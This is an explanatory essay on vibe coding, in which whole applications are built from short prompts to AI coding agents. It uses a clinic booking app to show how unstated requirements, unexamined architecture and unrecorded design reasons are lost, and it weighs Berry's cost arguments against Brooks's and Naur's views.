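# Building whole software projects from short chat prompts: what is lost when requirements and design reasons are never written down

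## What a one-prompt software project leaves unwritten

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI model in ordinary language and judging the result by how it behaves, while reading little or none of the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a social media post in February 2025. He wrote that he talked to his coding tool by voice, accepted every change without reading it, and pasted error messages back in with no comment, which usually fixed the errors. The code grew beyond what he could follow without studying it. He thought this was "not too bad" for "throwaway weekend projects".

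People soon began using the term more loosely than that description allows. By March 2025 the software engineer Simon Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, was complaining that people used it for anything they wrote with AI help. He uses it only for code that nobody reviews. By his definition, a programmer who lets a model write the code, then reads it, tests it and can explain it to a colleague is doing ordinary software development. The disagreement continues, and Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, had to use two definitions in their review of 266 sources. The minimum definition requires only that a person steers in natural language while a model generates and revises the code. The stricter one adds Karpathy's two features, which are little or no line-by-line review and accepting the code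 based on how it is seen to behave. The strict sense matters more for what goes unwritten, because a person who never opens the code can notice only what shows on the screen.

Professionals have been moving towards vibe coding in the strict sense without quite meaning to. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviews every line that agents write for him, even in production software. He compared this to using another team's service at a large company, where he would not read the code until something broke. The comparison made him uneasy because a coding tool, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose.

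### How common it is, and what agents can finish

Karpathy watched while his tool edited code. A coding agent of late 2026 is a language model that can read and write files, run commands and test its own work over many steps, so a person can ask it to build a whole application and come back later.

Direct counts of one-prompt projects are hard to find, but related figures are large. Users start 1.2 million projects a week on Lovable, a Swedish service that builds web apps from descriptions, according to its head of growth, Elena Verna (2026), in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* Lovable's first report on its users, covered by the technology news site The Next Web, puts the share of non-technical builders at 80%. Both figures are the company's own. Among programmers, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found traces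 of agents in about 72% of 12,794 recent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, against 26% of older projects. They sampled only projects with at least 100 recorded changes and 5,000 lines of code, which they suspect favours agent users. A trace of an agent also does not show that anyone delegated the whole job. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of logged sessions between developers and agents, offers slightly more direct evidence. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. The study calls those sessions vibe coding, though it did not measure whether anybody read the code.

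Developers at large companies are more cautious. Those who took part in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small, well-defined tasks on production software, which take an agent a minute or less.

Agents' ability to build whole applications improved quickly in 2026. The testing company Vals AI gives models a description of a web application, less than a page long, and up to five hours to build it. A second agent then opens the result in a browser and clicks through tasks such as signing up or submitting a form. A test passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, and the score is the average share of tests passed per application. In March 2026, *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues) reported a best score of 61.8%. On Vals AI's November leaderboard, also titled *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.77%, averaging about 41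 minutes and $22 per application.

### The clinic prompt

Take the prompt "Build an app where patients can book appointments at my clinic". An agent of this standard can be expected to return a working site with a login page, a calendar and a button that confirms the booking. Anyone who has worked at a clinic's front desk could still ask the owner questions like these:

- Who may see whose bookings? A receptionist presumably sees all of them, but does a doctor, and does a parent see a sixteen-year-old's?
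- Two patients press the button for the same slot in the same second. Who gets it?
- How late may a patient cancel, and does the free slot go back on the calendar or to a waiting list?
- In which time zone does the system store a nine o'clock appointment, and what happens when the clocks change?
- How long does the clinic keep records, and may a patient delete them?
- If a card payment fails after the patient has picked a slot, does the booking stand?
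- How does a patient prove who they are?
- Does a first consultation take the same time as a repeat prescription? Do some visits need a particular room?
- Do reminders go out by text or email, and may they mention the reason for the visit?
- What does the front desk do on a morning when the app is down?

A running program does something in each of these cases, so the finished code determines what happens in nearly all of them, even those nobody thought about. If the code doesn't handle simultaneous bookings, for instance, two patients may get the same slot.

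Engineers call such a prompt underspecified, meaning that several programs with different behaviour would satisfy it. For example, the owner's sentence would allow an app that lets patients cancel a minute before an appointment or one that stops cancellations the day before.

A requirement is something the software must do, or a condition it must meet, for its users or owner to accept it. "Patients can cancel online until 24 hours before the visit" is a requirement. A non-functional requirement concerns how well the software works, including its security, privacy, speed and reliability, rather than which features it has. For example, no patient must be able to read another patient's bookings. This requirement is easy to miss in a trial run, because an owner who tests the app alone with a single account sees only her own bookings, even if the app reveals everybody's to anyone who changes a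 number in the web address. Willison describes a good part of the engineer's job as balancing requirements "both explicit and implied", and most of the implied ones on his list, including security, accessibility and maintainability, are non-functional.

A specification is a written statement of requirements precise enough to check a program against. For example, a tester can open two browsers to check the requirement "When two patients request the same slot, exactly one receives it and the other sees the next free time." "The app should handle double bookings" is not precise enough to check.

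Architecture means the choices that shape a whole system and are hard to reverse, such as its database, its division into parts and its access rules. In the clinic app, the rule that patients see only their own bookings could be enforced in the web page or in the database. Patients using the page would see no difference, but a rule enforced only in the page doesn't stop someone from sending requests straight to the database. Moving the rule later may mean reworking every screen that reads a booking.

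Design rationale is the set of reasons behind a choice, including the alternatives rejected and the assumptions made. Suppose the app stores each appointment in the clinic's local time, with the name of its time zone. For appointments months ahead, this is safer than storing them in UTC, the world's reference clock, as many programmers would. Governments sometimes change their daylight-saving rules, and a patient with a nine o'clock appointment should still arrive at nine. The code contains only the column of local times, not this rationale, so some teams record their reasons in short dated notes called architecture decision records.

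### Three separate losses

A one-prompt project can lack a requirement that nobody stated, an examination of a choice that a person or the AI made, and a record of the reason for that choice. These may feel like a single gap to the person who typed the prompt, but a project can easily lack one without lacking the others.

Suppose the clinic's owner hires an engineer who compares two databases, tries both and files a note explaining the choice. Neither of them thinks of parents who book for their children. The design reasons are on file and only this requirement is missing, but a father with two small daughters still can't use the app to book for them.

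Suppose the owner of a booking system states that patients may see only their own bookings. The agent puts the check in the web page and notes in the documentation that it did so for simplicity. The requirement and a reason are both written down, but no person has considered whether simplicity is a good enough reason in a system that holds medical information. Written reasons used to be a fair sign that someone had thought about the matter. Willison points out that in half an hour he can now produce a project with a hundred commits, a polished README and tests for every line, and that he cannot distinguish it by looking from one that took great care.

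The appointment times show how the reason for a decision can be lost even when the decision survives in the code. The owner explains that a nine o'clock appointment must stay at nine o'clock, discusses both ways of storing the time with the agent, and chooses local time for good reasons. The app works correctly, but those reasons appear only in the chat. A year later, another developer or agent finds the local times, assumes they are a beginner's mistake and converts them all to UTC. At the next change in the daylight-saving rules, patients arrive an hour early or late.

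These losses also cause problems at different times. A missing requirement shows up when a user runs into it, perhaps in the first week. A poor choice about structure can go unnoticed until the clinic opens a second branch or someone probes the site for weaknesses. A missing reason matters only if someone wants to change the code.

An unwritten requirement does not always lead to a fault in the program. An agent may well block double bookings even if the owner never mentioned them. She then has the right behaviour but doesn't know that it is there or that a later change could remove it. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents add the right behaviour without being asked.

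Requirements can also emerge after the first prompt. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 11,579 programming sessions by Tang and colleagues, who found that developers rarely specified a task at the outset and refined their requests as they went. An owner who sees a patient cancel a minute before the appointment and complains to the agent has belatedly stated a requirement. Unless someone copies it into the project, it exists only in a chat log that the next person to work on the code may never see.

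### Delegation against something more exact

People can give an agent a whole project with more than a one-sentence prompt, and the largest jobs that agents have completed in tests come with a precise target. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and the result passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

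In that task the agent can run the original program as often as it likes, read the documentation and look at sample tests. Epoch AI says that together these "act as a precise specification". If a clinic already had a booking program and wanted a copy, the agent could answer most of the ten questions by trying the old program out. This largely removes the problem of unstated requirements, at least for anything the old program does. The other losses can remain, because the agent still devises the internal structure, which nobody has to examine, and it cannot tell from the old program's behaviour why its makers wanted that behaviour. Rewrites of large existing programs have the same advantage over the clinic prompt and the same limit.

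Vibe Code Bench falls between these two cases. Its descriptions are short and non-technical, like the clinic prompt, but Tran and colleagues made sure that each contains everything its tests check, and reviewers checked them for missing information. They also fixed the main technologies in advance, including the database, because the applications otherwise varied too much to evaluate consistently. A score of 93.77% is strong evidence that an agent can build what a description specifies. It does not measure what happens when a description omits a feature such as cancellation, because the benchmark deliberately avoids testing omitted features. The tests work by clicking through the application, so the score also does not reflect whether the reasons for design decisions were recorded.

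The length of a prompt is by itself a poor guide to how much of the software's behaviour it specifies. A few words that point to a good test suite can specify more than three pages of description, though a test suite specifies only the cases it covers. Losses are likely to be greatest when a one-sentence prompt is the only statement of the requirements.

### Where the losses may not matter

Plenty of software can do without written requirements and design reasons. Karpathy had weekend projects in mind for vibe coding, and Willison, who has published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments, recommends it to beginners and experts alike. He sees little objection to a personal tool whose bugs can harm only its maker. He is wary when a program handles passwords or private data, sends heavy traffic to other people's services, or can run up an unlimited bill, and he calls vibe coding "grossly irresponsible"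 for software that holds other people's information.

A prototype can also be a quick way to find requirements. If the clinic's owner wants a mock-up with invented patients to show her staff on Tuesday, she can ignore almost every question on the list, and the receptionist will probably raise many of them soon after seeing it. Siddeeq and colleagues found that their sources report prototyping more often than production use, which suggests that much vibe coding is limited to this safer use.

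People start using prototypes as real systems. The Next Web reported that in Lovable's own survey, eight in ten users planned to make money from what they built. Many of those projects will never have a customer. But the clinic's mock-up already has a login page and a working calendar, so the clinic could put it into use just by giving a patient the address.

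## Theory: how a short request becomes a complete program

The clinic owner's sentence fits many booking apps, and she receives one of them. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, describe this with sets. They write d for a description and I(d) for the set of programs that are feasible readings of it. The program the person wants is one member of I(d). If the set also contains programs that behave differently, the description is underspecified.

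One of Richter and Papadakis's examples is a programming exercise that asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number, whole or decimal, on every trial, but the correct answer under the exercise's tests was the largest whole number. Both readings fit the request. Richter and Papadakis use the term semantic collapse for cases like this, in which a model gives the same interpretation every time, with no sign that others exist.

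Two programs count as the same interpretation of a request if they give the same outputs on a chosen set of test inputs, even if their code differs. The choice of inputs therefore affects which programs count as the same. For example, if the inputs never include two bookings for one slot in the same second, an app that prevents double bookings and an app that allows them look identical.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which the prompt must omit something essential. The colour of the confirm button would not usually qualify. This definition is closer to the owner's practical problem, since she needs the agent to return one of the many programs in I(d) that she would be happy with.

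### The arithmetic of defaults

Suppose the clinic prompt leaves twenty choices open and each has two possible answers, such as whether patients can cancel online on the day of the visit. The answers combine into 2^20 = 1,048,576 different programs. The agent has to settle every choice, and the answer it picks when nobody has raised the question is a default. If each default suits the owner with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that all twenty suit her is 0.9^20, or about 12%. On average, two defaults will be wrong for her. For an even chance that all twenty suit her, each would have to suit her with a probability of nearly 0.97.

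Both the twenty and the 0.9 are made up, but Yang and colleagues measured something similar for prompts that instruct chat applications, such as a travel adviser. They collected 60 plausible requirements, wrote prompts that each left out half of the requirements for a task, and checked the replies. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of replies. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather when it matters. These were chat models from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about a coding agent of late 2026. The gap between format and conditional requirements is more worrying for the clinic, because many of the owner's open questions are conditional, such as what happens if a payment fails or if two patients want the same slot.

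The independence assumption is a simplification. Some choices disappear once the agent has made others. If the app takes no card payments, for example, nobody has to decide what happens when a card fails, so the true number of programs is smaller than a million. Also, if one default suits an owner, the others are more likely to suit her too. In the extreme case, 90% of owners run such ordinary clinics that all twenty defaults suit them, and the other 10% run such unusual ones that none do. The chance of an app with nothing wrong is then 90% instead of 12%. The average number of wrong defaults per app is still two, but they are all in the apps of the 10% with unusual clinics.

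Real agents show this clustering. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), two agents built the same web application in 12 sessions, from prompts that stated the features but left the security choices open. All 12 results blocked attempts to reach files outside the intended folder, and none limited repeated failed logins. An owner who needed that limit would probably not have got it by running the prompt again. Results also depended on the framework, the ready-made code an application is built on. Both agents passed 92% to 96% of the tests of stated requirements with FastAPI, a Python framework, but averaged 73% to 75% with Next.js, a JavaScript one. About half of the gap came from six tests that FastAPI's built-in features handle automatically, so one choice affected six results. The exact scores are rough because each pairing of agent and framework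 had only three runs.

### What fills the gap

*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) coined the term "vibe architecting" for architecture that results from prompts instead of deliberate, recorded design. The paper surveys six coding tools and identifies five mechanisms by which agents make architectural choices that hardly anybody reviews.

Choosing a model influences the design before the user writes a prompt, because different models structure code differently. In Ong and Vikati's sessions, Claude Code always protected passwords with the bcrypt library, while Codex always used functions built into the programming language. Both methods are sound, but in two of its six sessions Codex also wrote its own code for login tokens, which someone should review. The sessions compared whole products, so the model may not be the only cause of these differences.

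Task decomposition is how an agent splits up a job. Claude Code can hand parts of the work to sub-agents that each write separate files, so the program is divided the same way as the tasks. If one sub-agent writes the clinic's calendar and another writes the reminders, each part may have its own version of the rule for cancelled appointments.

Default configuration covers everything the developer could have set but didn't. A developer can add a context file, such as AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents about a project's structure and rules. Without one, Konrad and colleagues write, agents fall back on patterns from their training data. These patterns are strong. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) examined responses to 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tool, such as "add user authentication". When Claude Code made a clear choice of payment service, it picked Stripe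 91% of the time. The most frequently chosen tool was the same across three Claude models in 18 of 20 categories. Ong and Vikati could not tell whether these favourites are better or merely more common in the training data.

Scaffolding means starting from a template. Whoever wrote it chose the framework, database, login system and hosting before the clinic's owner typed anything. Three popular app builders, Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, all start from React, TypeScript and Tailwind. When an agent generates the whole project itself, it makes these choices in one go and usually gives no reasons.

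Integration protocols determine how the finished system connects to other services. Some tools use a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Older tools write each connection directly into the code, which ties the system to the platform that generated it.

All five mechanisms concern structure. They don't explain how the agent chooses a cancellation deadline, which it presumably takes from the many booking systems in its training data.

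Konrad and colleagues illustrated their argument by having Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts.

| What the prompt asked for | Lines of code | Files | Main parts of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to product questions from a FAQ | 141 | 2 | FAQ loader, chat handler |
| Replies as structured data, checked against a schema | 472 | 4 | Schema, retry handler, fallback replies |
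| Access to a knowledge base, customer accounts and a human colleague | 827 | 6 | Tool registry, agent loop, database |

The three prompts differ in more than wording, although the paper describes them as the same task reworded. A chatbot that looks up customer accounts needs code that a FAQ chatbot doesn't. The paper also reports only one run of each prompt, with one agent, and calls the result an illustration, not a proof. Claude Code's own additions are more telling, because it added a database and fallback replies that none of the prompts mentions, as the paper summarises them.

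Ong and Vikati came closer to testing wording with the task held fixed. In their survey of tool choices, they phrased each request in five ways, and Claude Code's choice stayed the same about 76% of the time on average. The existing project made more difference. For hosting, Claude Code chose Vercel for every JavaScript web project and Railway for 82% of the Python ones. Forgetting to mention a capability is probably a bigger risk for an owner than phrasing the request badly.

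### What a late correction costs

If two of twenty defaults are wrong, the damage depends on how much work it takes to change them. Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, thinks it takes a lot. His paper *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software* starts with a story he tells his students, about a boss who orders his programmers to start work while he finds out what the customer wants. A one-prompt project also starts before the requirements are known, but there may never be anyone who goes to find them out.

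Let C be the cost of writing the early version. Many of Berry's students have worked in companies where this happened, and most remember having to change between 10% and 40% of the code. Berry takes the lowest figure, 10%, and assumes that a late change costs ten times as much as writing the code correctly the first time. The corrections then cost 10 × 0.1 × C, which equals C, so starting early doubles the total cost to 2C. (His printed formula has a plus sign after the 10, which should be a multiplication sign.) In general, if a fraction f of the code must change and late changes cost m times as much, the total is C × (1 + m × f).

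He then applies this reasoning to AI. Early reports found about a quarter of ChatGPT's code to be wrong, so the corrections alone would cost 2.5 times as much as writing the code by hand. He expects the real figure to be higher, because people must first study code they did not write. He presents this as a hypothesis that is hard to test, because volunteers can spare only two or three hours, which is too short for a realistic system, and few companies would pay to build the same large system twice.

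The argument depends heavily on the multiplier of ten, which has weak support. Berry takes it from a table in a 2010 NASA report and adds some later studies. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the nine older entries in that table and found that only one, from 1981, used data from real projects, while four were fictitious examples. One of the studies Berry added, of a car-industry project at Bosch, gives a multiplier of about five for requirements errors found during coding.

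Berry also seems to use a different baseline from the table. The table compares the cost of a late fix with the cost of fixing the same error during requirements work, when the team may only have to rewrite a sentence. Berry multiplies the cost of writing the code, which is usually much larger.

Menzies and colleagues also examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers logged the time they spent on defects. The median requirements error took 13 minutes to fix at the requirements review, 10 minutes in the first tests of the code and 24 minutes in tests of the whole system. Nearly all such differences were statistically indistinguishable from noise, and the largest clear increase was threefold. Even if a late change took three times as much effort as writing the code, Berry's 10% would add only 30% to the total effort.

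These teams worked carefully, however, with checklists, inspections of one another's work and a coach. The typical project had six people and lasted two months. Menzies and colleagues doubt that the method explains their result, but their data cover projects only up to delivery. The clinic's owner has no coach, and she may discover her mistakes only after patients have started booking.

Changing a requirement late is likely to take more work because, as McConnell (2001) argues, a project's design, code, tests and documentation all depend on its requirements, whether the team builds everything at once or in small releases. *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a post on the blog of the programmers' association ACCU, reports that fix times generally rise, but calls the very large multipliers discredited folklore. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (It Will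 Never Work in Theory, 2021) checked four undergraduate textbooks and found that all of them still showed an exponential rise. Late changes probably do take more work, but these sources don't support a fixed factor of ten.

Meanwhile, C has fallen sharply. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $22 per application on Vibe Code Bench, and even twice that is a very small bill. Berry tells his students that the best response to code built on wrong requirements is to throw it away, work out the requirements properly and start again. He complains that no manager will do this because none can bear to waste the investment. An owner who has spent $22 has little to lose by following his advice and can do so the same afternoon.

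Some mistakes remain hard to correct even when code is easy to rewrite. Somebody still has to notice that a requirement is missing. If the app kept no log of who opened which booking for six months, new code cannot recover that history, and a later version cannot undo a leak of patient records. A complete rebuild can also lose good defaults that the owner never knew about. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts to newer versions of a model, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

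### Learning what to want from a working version

The definition of underspecification assumes that the wanted program exists, at least in the owner's head, before the agent writes anything. Many software engineers have thought this unrealistic. In 1982 William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* against the idea that a team should finish its specification before building. Brooks (1986) went further in *No Silver Bullet* and considered it impossible for clients, even with an engineer's help, to specify modern software completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. He recommended building quick prototypes to discover the requirements.

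If Brooks is right, the owner could not have known some of the requirements missing from the clinic prompt when she wrote it. She may have to watch the app in use to learn that half of her patients want to see the same nurse every time. A week of writing beforehand might have produced ten pages that left out that fact and included several rules nobody needed. Brooks thought the hard part of building software was deciding what it should do, and that better tools for writing code would not remove this difficulty. A coding agent does make his remedy of trying successive versions much faster, since an owner can try several in a day.

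The owner only has to find the defaults that are wrong for her, two on average, and ask for them to be changed, rather than search through a million programs.

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a small case of this. Its author asked Claude Code for an app that would tell him when to leave home for his bus. The app was working in about two minutes, and its first prediction was accurate, but for a bus going in the opposite direction. He concluded that he should have started with a one-sentence requirement naming his destination, which would have prevented the mistake. But he found the error the first time he tried the app, and it only led to a walk that he says he enjoyed.

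For many technical choices, the owner has no preference that a specification could record. She has probably never heard of the file-access trick that was blocked in all 12 of Ong and Vikati's sessions, so she would have had to guess if the agent had asked her about it. A convention among experienced programmers is a better guide here than her opinion. The same may be true of frameworks. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports a consistent advantage for mainstream frameworks in an experiment where agents received a task and a named set of technologies and had to fix their own errors without human help. A novice who insists on an unusual framework may therefore get a worse app, although the same advantage could keep popular tools popular after better ones have appeared.

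Brooks himself noted that prototypes typically perform the main tasks but make no attempt to handle exceptions or invalid input. A prototype may therefore not reveal flaws like the one in the O'Reilly article, where a well-written web service lets any logged-in user delete anyone else's data because nobody had written down that only administrators may delete. The bus app's creator found his mistake by waiting at a bus stop, but the owner of such a service could use it for a year without noticing the flaw.

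Brooks also partly supports Berry's side. He wrote that no other part of the work is harder to fix later than the requirements, which was one of his reasons for wanting clients to try early versions. Berry once took a more even-handed view. Berry and Wing (1984) observed that teams had produced good software both by writing a specification first and by building a prototype first. They suggested that both methods worked because the team was thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when it wrote the final program. An owner gets that benefit if she learns from her first app and then orders a second one, but if she puts the first app straight into service, she may never have thought the problem through.

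People can also combine the two methods. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) describe Barry Boehm's spiral model, in which a team reassesses its risks in every round and then develops prototypes and specifications to address them. The clinic could test three calendar layouts with its patients and, before anyone builds anything, write down who may read a booking.

### What each side predicts

If Berry is right, an owner who spends two days on requirements before her first prompt should spend less in total, counting both her time and the agent's fees, than one who starts prompting immediately. Corrections should take more time and money the later they are made. People should also take longer to correct an agent's code than their own, even when both programs implement the same requirements.

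If Brooks is right, the owner who starts at once and revises should reach an app she likes sooner than the careful owner, who should have to rewrite much of her document after seeing the first version. Ordinary use should reveal most missing requirements early. If the case for conventional defaults is also right, the remaining mistakes should more often concern local facts, such as this clinic's cancellation policy, than standard technical matters, such as how to store a password.

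The two sides agree about requirements that ordinary use does not reveal, such as the rule that patients cannot read one another's bookings. Berry would expect such a rule, if unwritten, to take a lot of work to add later, and Brooks would not expect a prototype to show that it was missing. Both would therefore predict the worst results when an owner uses her first version with real patients and nobody has checked that it enforces these rules.

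## Theory: what a record of reasons is for

People can discover a missing requirement by using an app, as Brooks expected, because they can see what it does. Using the app does not reveal a missing reason, and by the time somebody needs that reason, the code may be all that is left to consult.

### One line of code with three possible histories

Suppose the clinic's app refuses any appointment longer than 15 minutes. A single line of code sets this limit. A year later, a new doctor asks for half-hour first consultations, and the owner hires a developer to make the app allow them.

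The limit might be a legal rule, perhaps because the public insurance scheme that covers most of the clinic's patients forbids longer visits. The developer should then keep the limit for insured patients, offer half-hour visits only to patients who pay for themselves, and add a test that fails if anybody later raises the limit for everyone.

The owner might simply have preferred short visits because her waiting room was overcrowded. She can change her mind, so the developer only needs to ask her, and could make the limit a setting for each doctor.

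The limit might also be an accident. The agent may have picked 15 because many booking systems use it, and nobody at the clinic noticed. In that case, the developer only needs to check that the calendar displays longer visits properly before raising the limit.

The line of code is the same in every case, and so is an automated test that tries to book 20 minutes and expects a refusal. Both show what the app does, but not who wanted it, which alternatives somebody rejected, what rule forced the choice, or whether anyone made it on purpose.

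Some wrong guesses do more harm than others. A developer who mistakes the legal rule for an accident could get the clinic into trouble with the insurer. If the developer instead takes the accident for a legal rule, a pointless limit stays in place, perhaps for years, and patients who need longer visits go elsewhere.

### Writing the reasons down

According to *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991), the design theorist Horst Rittel was the first to call for systematic records of design reasons, in 1972. Rittel thought there was no objective test for when a design problem is fully defined or who is right in a disagreement. Designers have to settle these matters anyway, by judgement and sometimes by politics. If he was right, a later reader cannot work out the reasons from the finished design and its requirements, because the reasons never followed from the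 requirements alone.

The records that Fischer and colleagues describe form a network of design questions, the answers designers selected or rejected, and the arguments for and against each answer. For the clinic, one question would be how long an appointment may last. The answers might include one limit for everybody, a limit for each doctor, and no limit.

Parnas and Clements conceded in *A Rational Design Process* (1986) that no software project proceeds rationally. Customers don't know exactly what they want, designers learn important details only while building, and some designers use a project to try out a favourite idea. Parnas and Clements advised teams to "fake it" by writing the documents that an ideal process would have produced. When a decision changes, the team rewrites the documents as if the new decision had been the plan all along. They compared this to the way mathematicians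 publish a polished proof and leave out the messy process of finding it.

They departed from the ideal in one respect, by recording every alternative they had considered and rejected, with the reasons. They expected to need these notes themselves, even a few hours later. As evidence that careful documents are useful, they described a requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft. Years after the software entered service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and people used it to describe what a proposed change could and could not alter. This is one case, reported by people with a stake in the method, and it concerns requirements more than reasons.

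Architecture decision records are a much smaller version of the same idea. Michael Nygard described them in 2011, and a record states what a team decided, why, and what it chose not to do, as Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, summarises it. One for the clinic might read:

> 14 March. Appointments last at most 15 minutes because the public insurer forbids longer visits. We considered a separate limit for each doctor but rejected it because nearly all our patients are insured. Long first consultations will need two visits. We will review this if the insurer changes its rules.

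A developer could read that in 20 seconds and would know which of the three changes to make.

### What documents leave out

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that any document could hold everything programmers know about their program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that this knowledge, which he called a theory, is the main product of programming. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is as it is. She can also see how a new request resembles something the program already does, and so where the change belongs. Naur thought nobody could write rules for recognizing such resemblances, just as nobody can state what makes two faces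 or two tunes alike.

His main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and received the annotated code, full documentation, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure, using facilities that the documentation discussed at length. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

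Naur concluded that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", but he also made the weaker claim that such attempts are costly and may produce a different theory. He advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

Good documents were not enough for group B in the compiler story, but this does not show that they were useless, because Naur had no group that worked without them. Group B's readers were also human, and an agent that can hold the code and all the design notes in view at once might have noticed the facilities they overlooked.

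A one-prompt app is an unusual case in Naur's account because no person ever has its theory, so in his terms the program is already dead when it is delivered. The owner knows the clinic but not the program. The agent relates the two while it works, but after the session ends, only what it wrote down remains of that work.

His remedy of starting again now takes little effort, as it does for Berry's students, but it assumes that the team can find out what the problem is. A second app built from the same prompt would be no more likely to follow the insurer's rule than the first, unless somebody remembered to mention it.

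Naur and the advocates of records are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. The insurer's rule is a fact that can be passed on in one sentence. Knowing how to add group bookings without spoiling the calendar's structure is closer to the knowledge group A had, and a decision record is less likely to convey it.

### How often developers fail to find out why

Several studies of professional developers, most of them at Microsoft, suggest that reasons were hard to find long before agents wrote code. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, surveyed the company's developers and interviewed eleven of them. Of the 19 possible problems listed in the survey, the one most often called serious was understanding the rationale behind a piece of code (66% of respondents). 82% agreed that it took a lot of effort to find out why code was the way it was, and 73% said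 the same about finding out whether it was meant as a temporary workaround. Only 17% had serious trouble understanding code they had written themselves a while ago, compared with 56% for other people's code. In vibe coding, developers don't write the code themselves, so all of it is like other people's code to them.

Surveys depend on memory, so direct observation is a useful check. Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007), in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, watched 17 Microsoft developers work for about 90 minutes each and noted every piece of information they looked for. They sorted the searches into 21 types. The question developers most often postponed or gave up on was what code had caused a program state, and the second was "Why was the code implemented this way?" For instance, when a value looked wrong, a developer needed to know whether the designer had overlooked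 it or had foreseen it and chosen to ignore it. The owner's developer has much the same difficulty with the 15-minute limit.

Fifteen of the 17 developers put off decisions because they lacked knowledge about the design. In most cases that knowledge existed only in a colleague's head. One developer described long meetings that ended in agreement, but "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". Many of the teams were fixing bugs at the time, which may have made some questions more common than usual.

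In *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code* (2010), LaToza and Myers asked developers which hard questions about code had come up in their recent work. The 179 respondents, again from Microsoft, reported 371 questions. Rationale was the largest of the 21 categories, though its 42 questions made up only about 11% of the total. Fifteen people had wondered why the code wasn't done in some other way, 14 why it was done this way, and nine whether it was "intentional, accidental, or a hack". These counts reflect which questions people remembered as hard, not how often they needed the answers.

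Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant report more reassuring findings in *Developers’ Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*. They interviewed and surveyed developers about the reasons for commits, which are saved changes to a project's code. Most respondents needed these reasons at least several times a week. They usually found them, and the average search was fairly short, although a hard one could take more than half an hour.

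The study also explains why some reasons are easy to find and others hard: developers used the word "rationale" for 15 different things. The usual tools for tracking code automatically store some of those they needed most often, including who made a change, when and where. Alternatives and constraints were among the hardest to find and the least often written down. Developers needed constraints several times a month but alternatives only several times a year. So human developers also tended to leave out the information missing from the 15-minute line, and the chance that anyone will need a particular piece of it is fairly low.

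### Whether written reasons answered later questions

Writing the reasons down does not guarantee that people will find their answers. Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, tested this with designers who were reusing an earlier mechanical engineering design and had documents describing that design and the reasons for it. Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale*, report that the documents answered 41% of the designers' questions.

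The 59% is weaker evidence against recording reasons than it first appears. According to Sutcliffe and Ryan, the questions that were answered included some about the reasons for decisions and the possible choices. Those left unanswered included how the design's interfaces behaved and how the device carried out its functions. In software, a reader can often find answers about behavior like this in the code. But Sutcliffe and Ryan give only examples of each kind of question, so we can't tell from their account how many "why" questions also went unanswered.

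Their own experiment examined the effort of making such records. About twelve software designers from one company learned a notation called QOC, for questions, options and criteria, and had 15 minutes to sketch a safety device for a gas jet. The designers spent 31% of their discussion on the notation itself, more than on any other topic, and often argued about whether an idea was an option or a criterion. Seven of them gave further feedback eight months later, and none of the seven had used QOC since or expected to. Several of their reasons had little to do with QOC's quality. They had received about 20 minutes of teaching, no manager had asked them to use it, and they mostly worked on new versions of old software. But they also thought it took too much time for the benefit it gave them.

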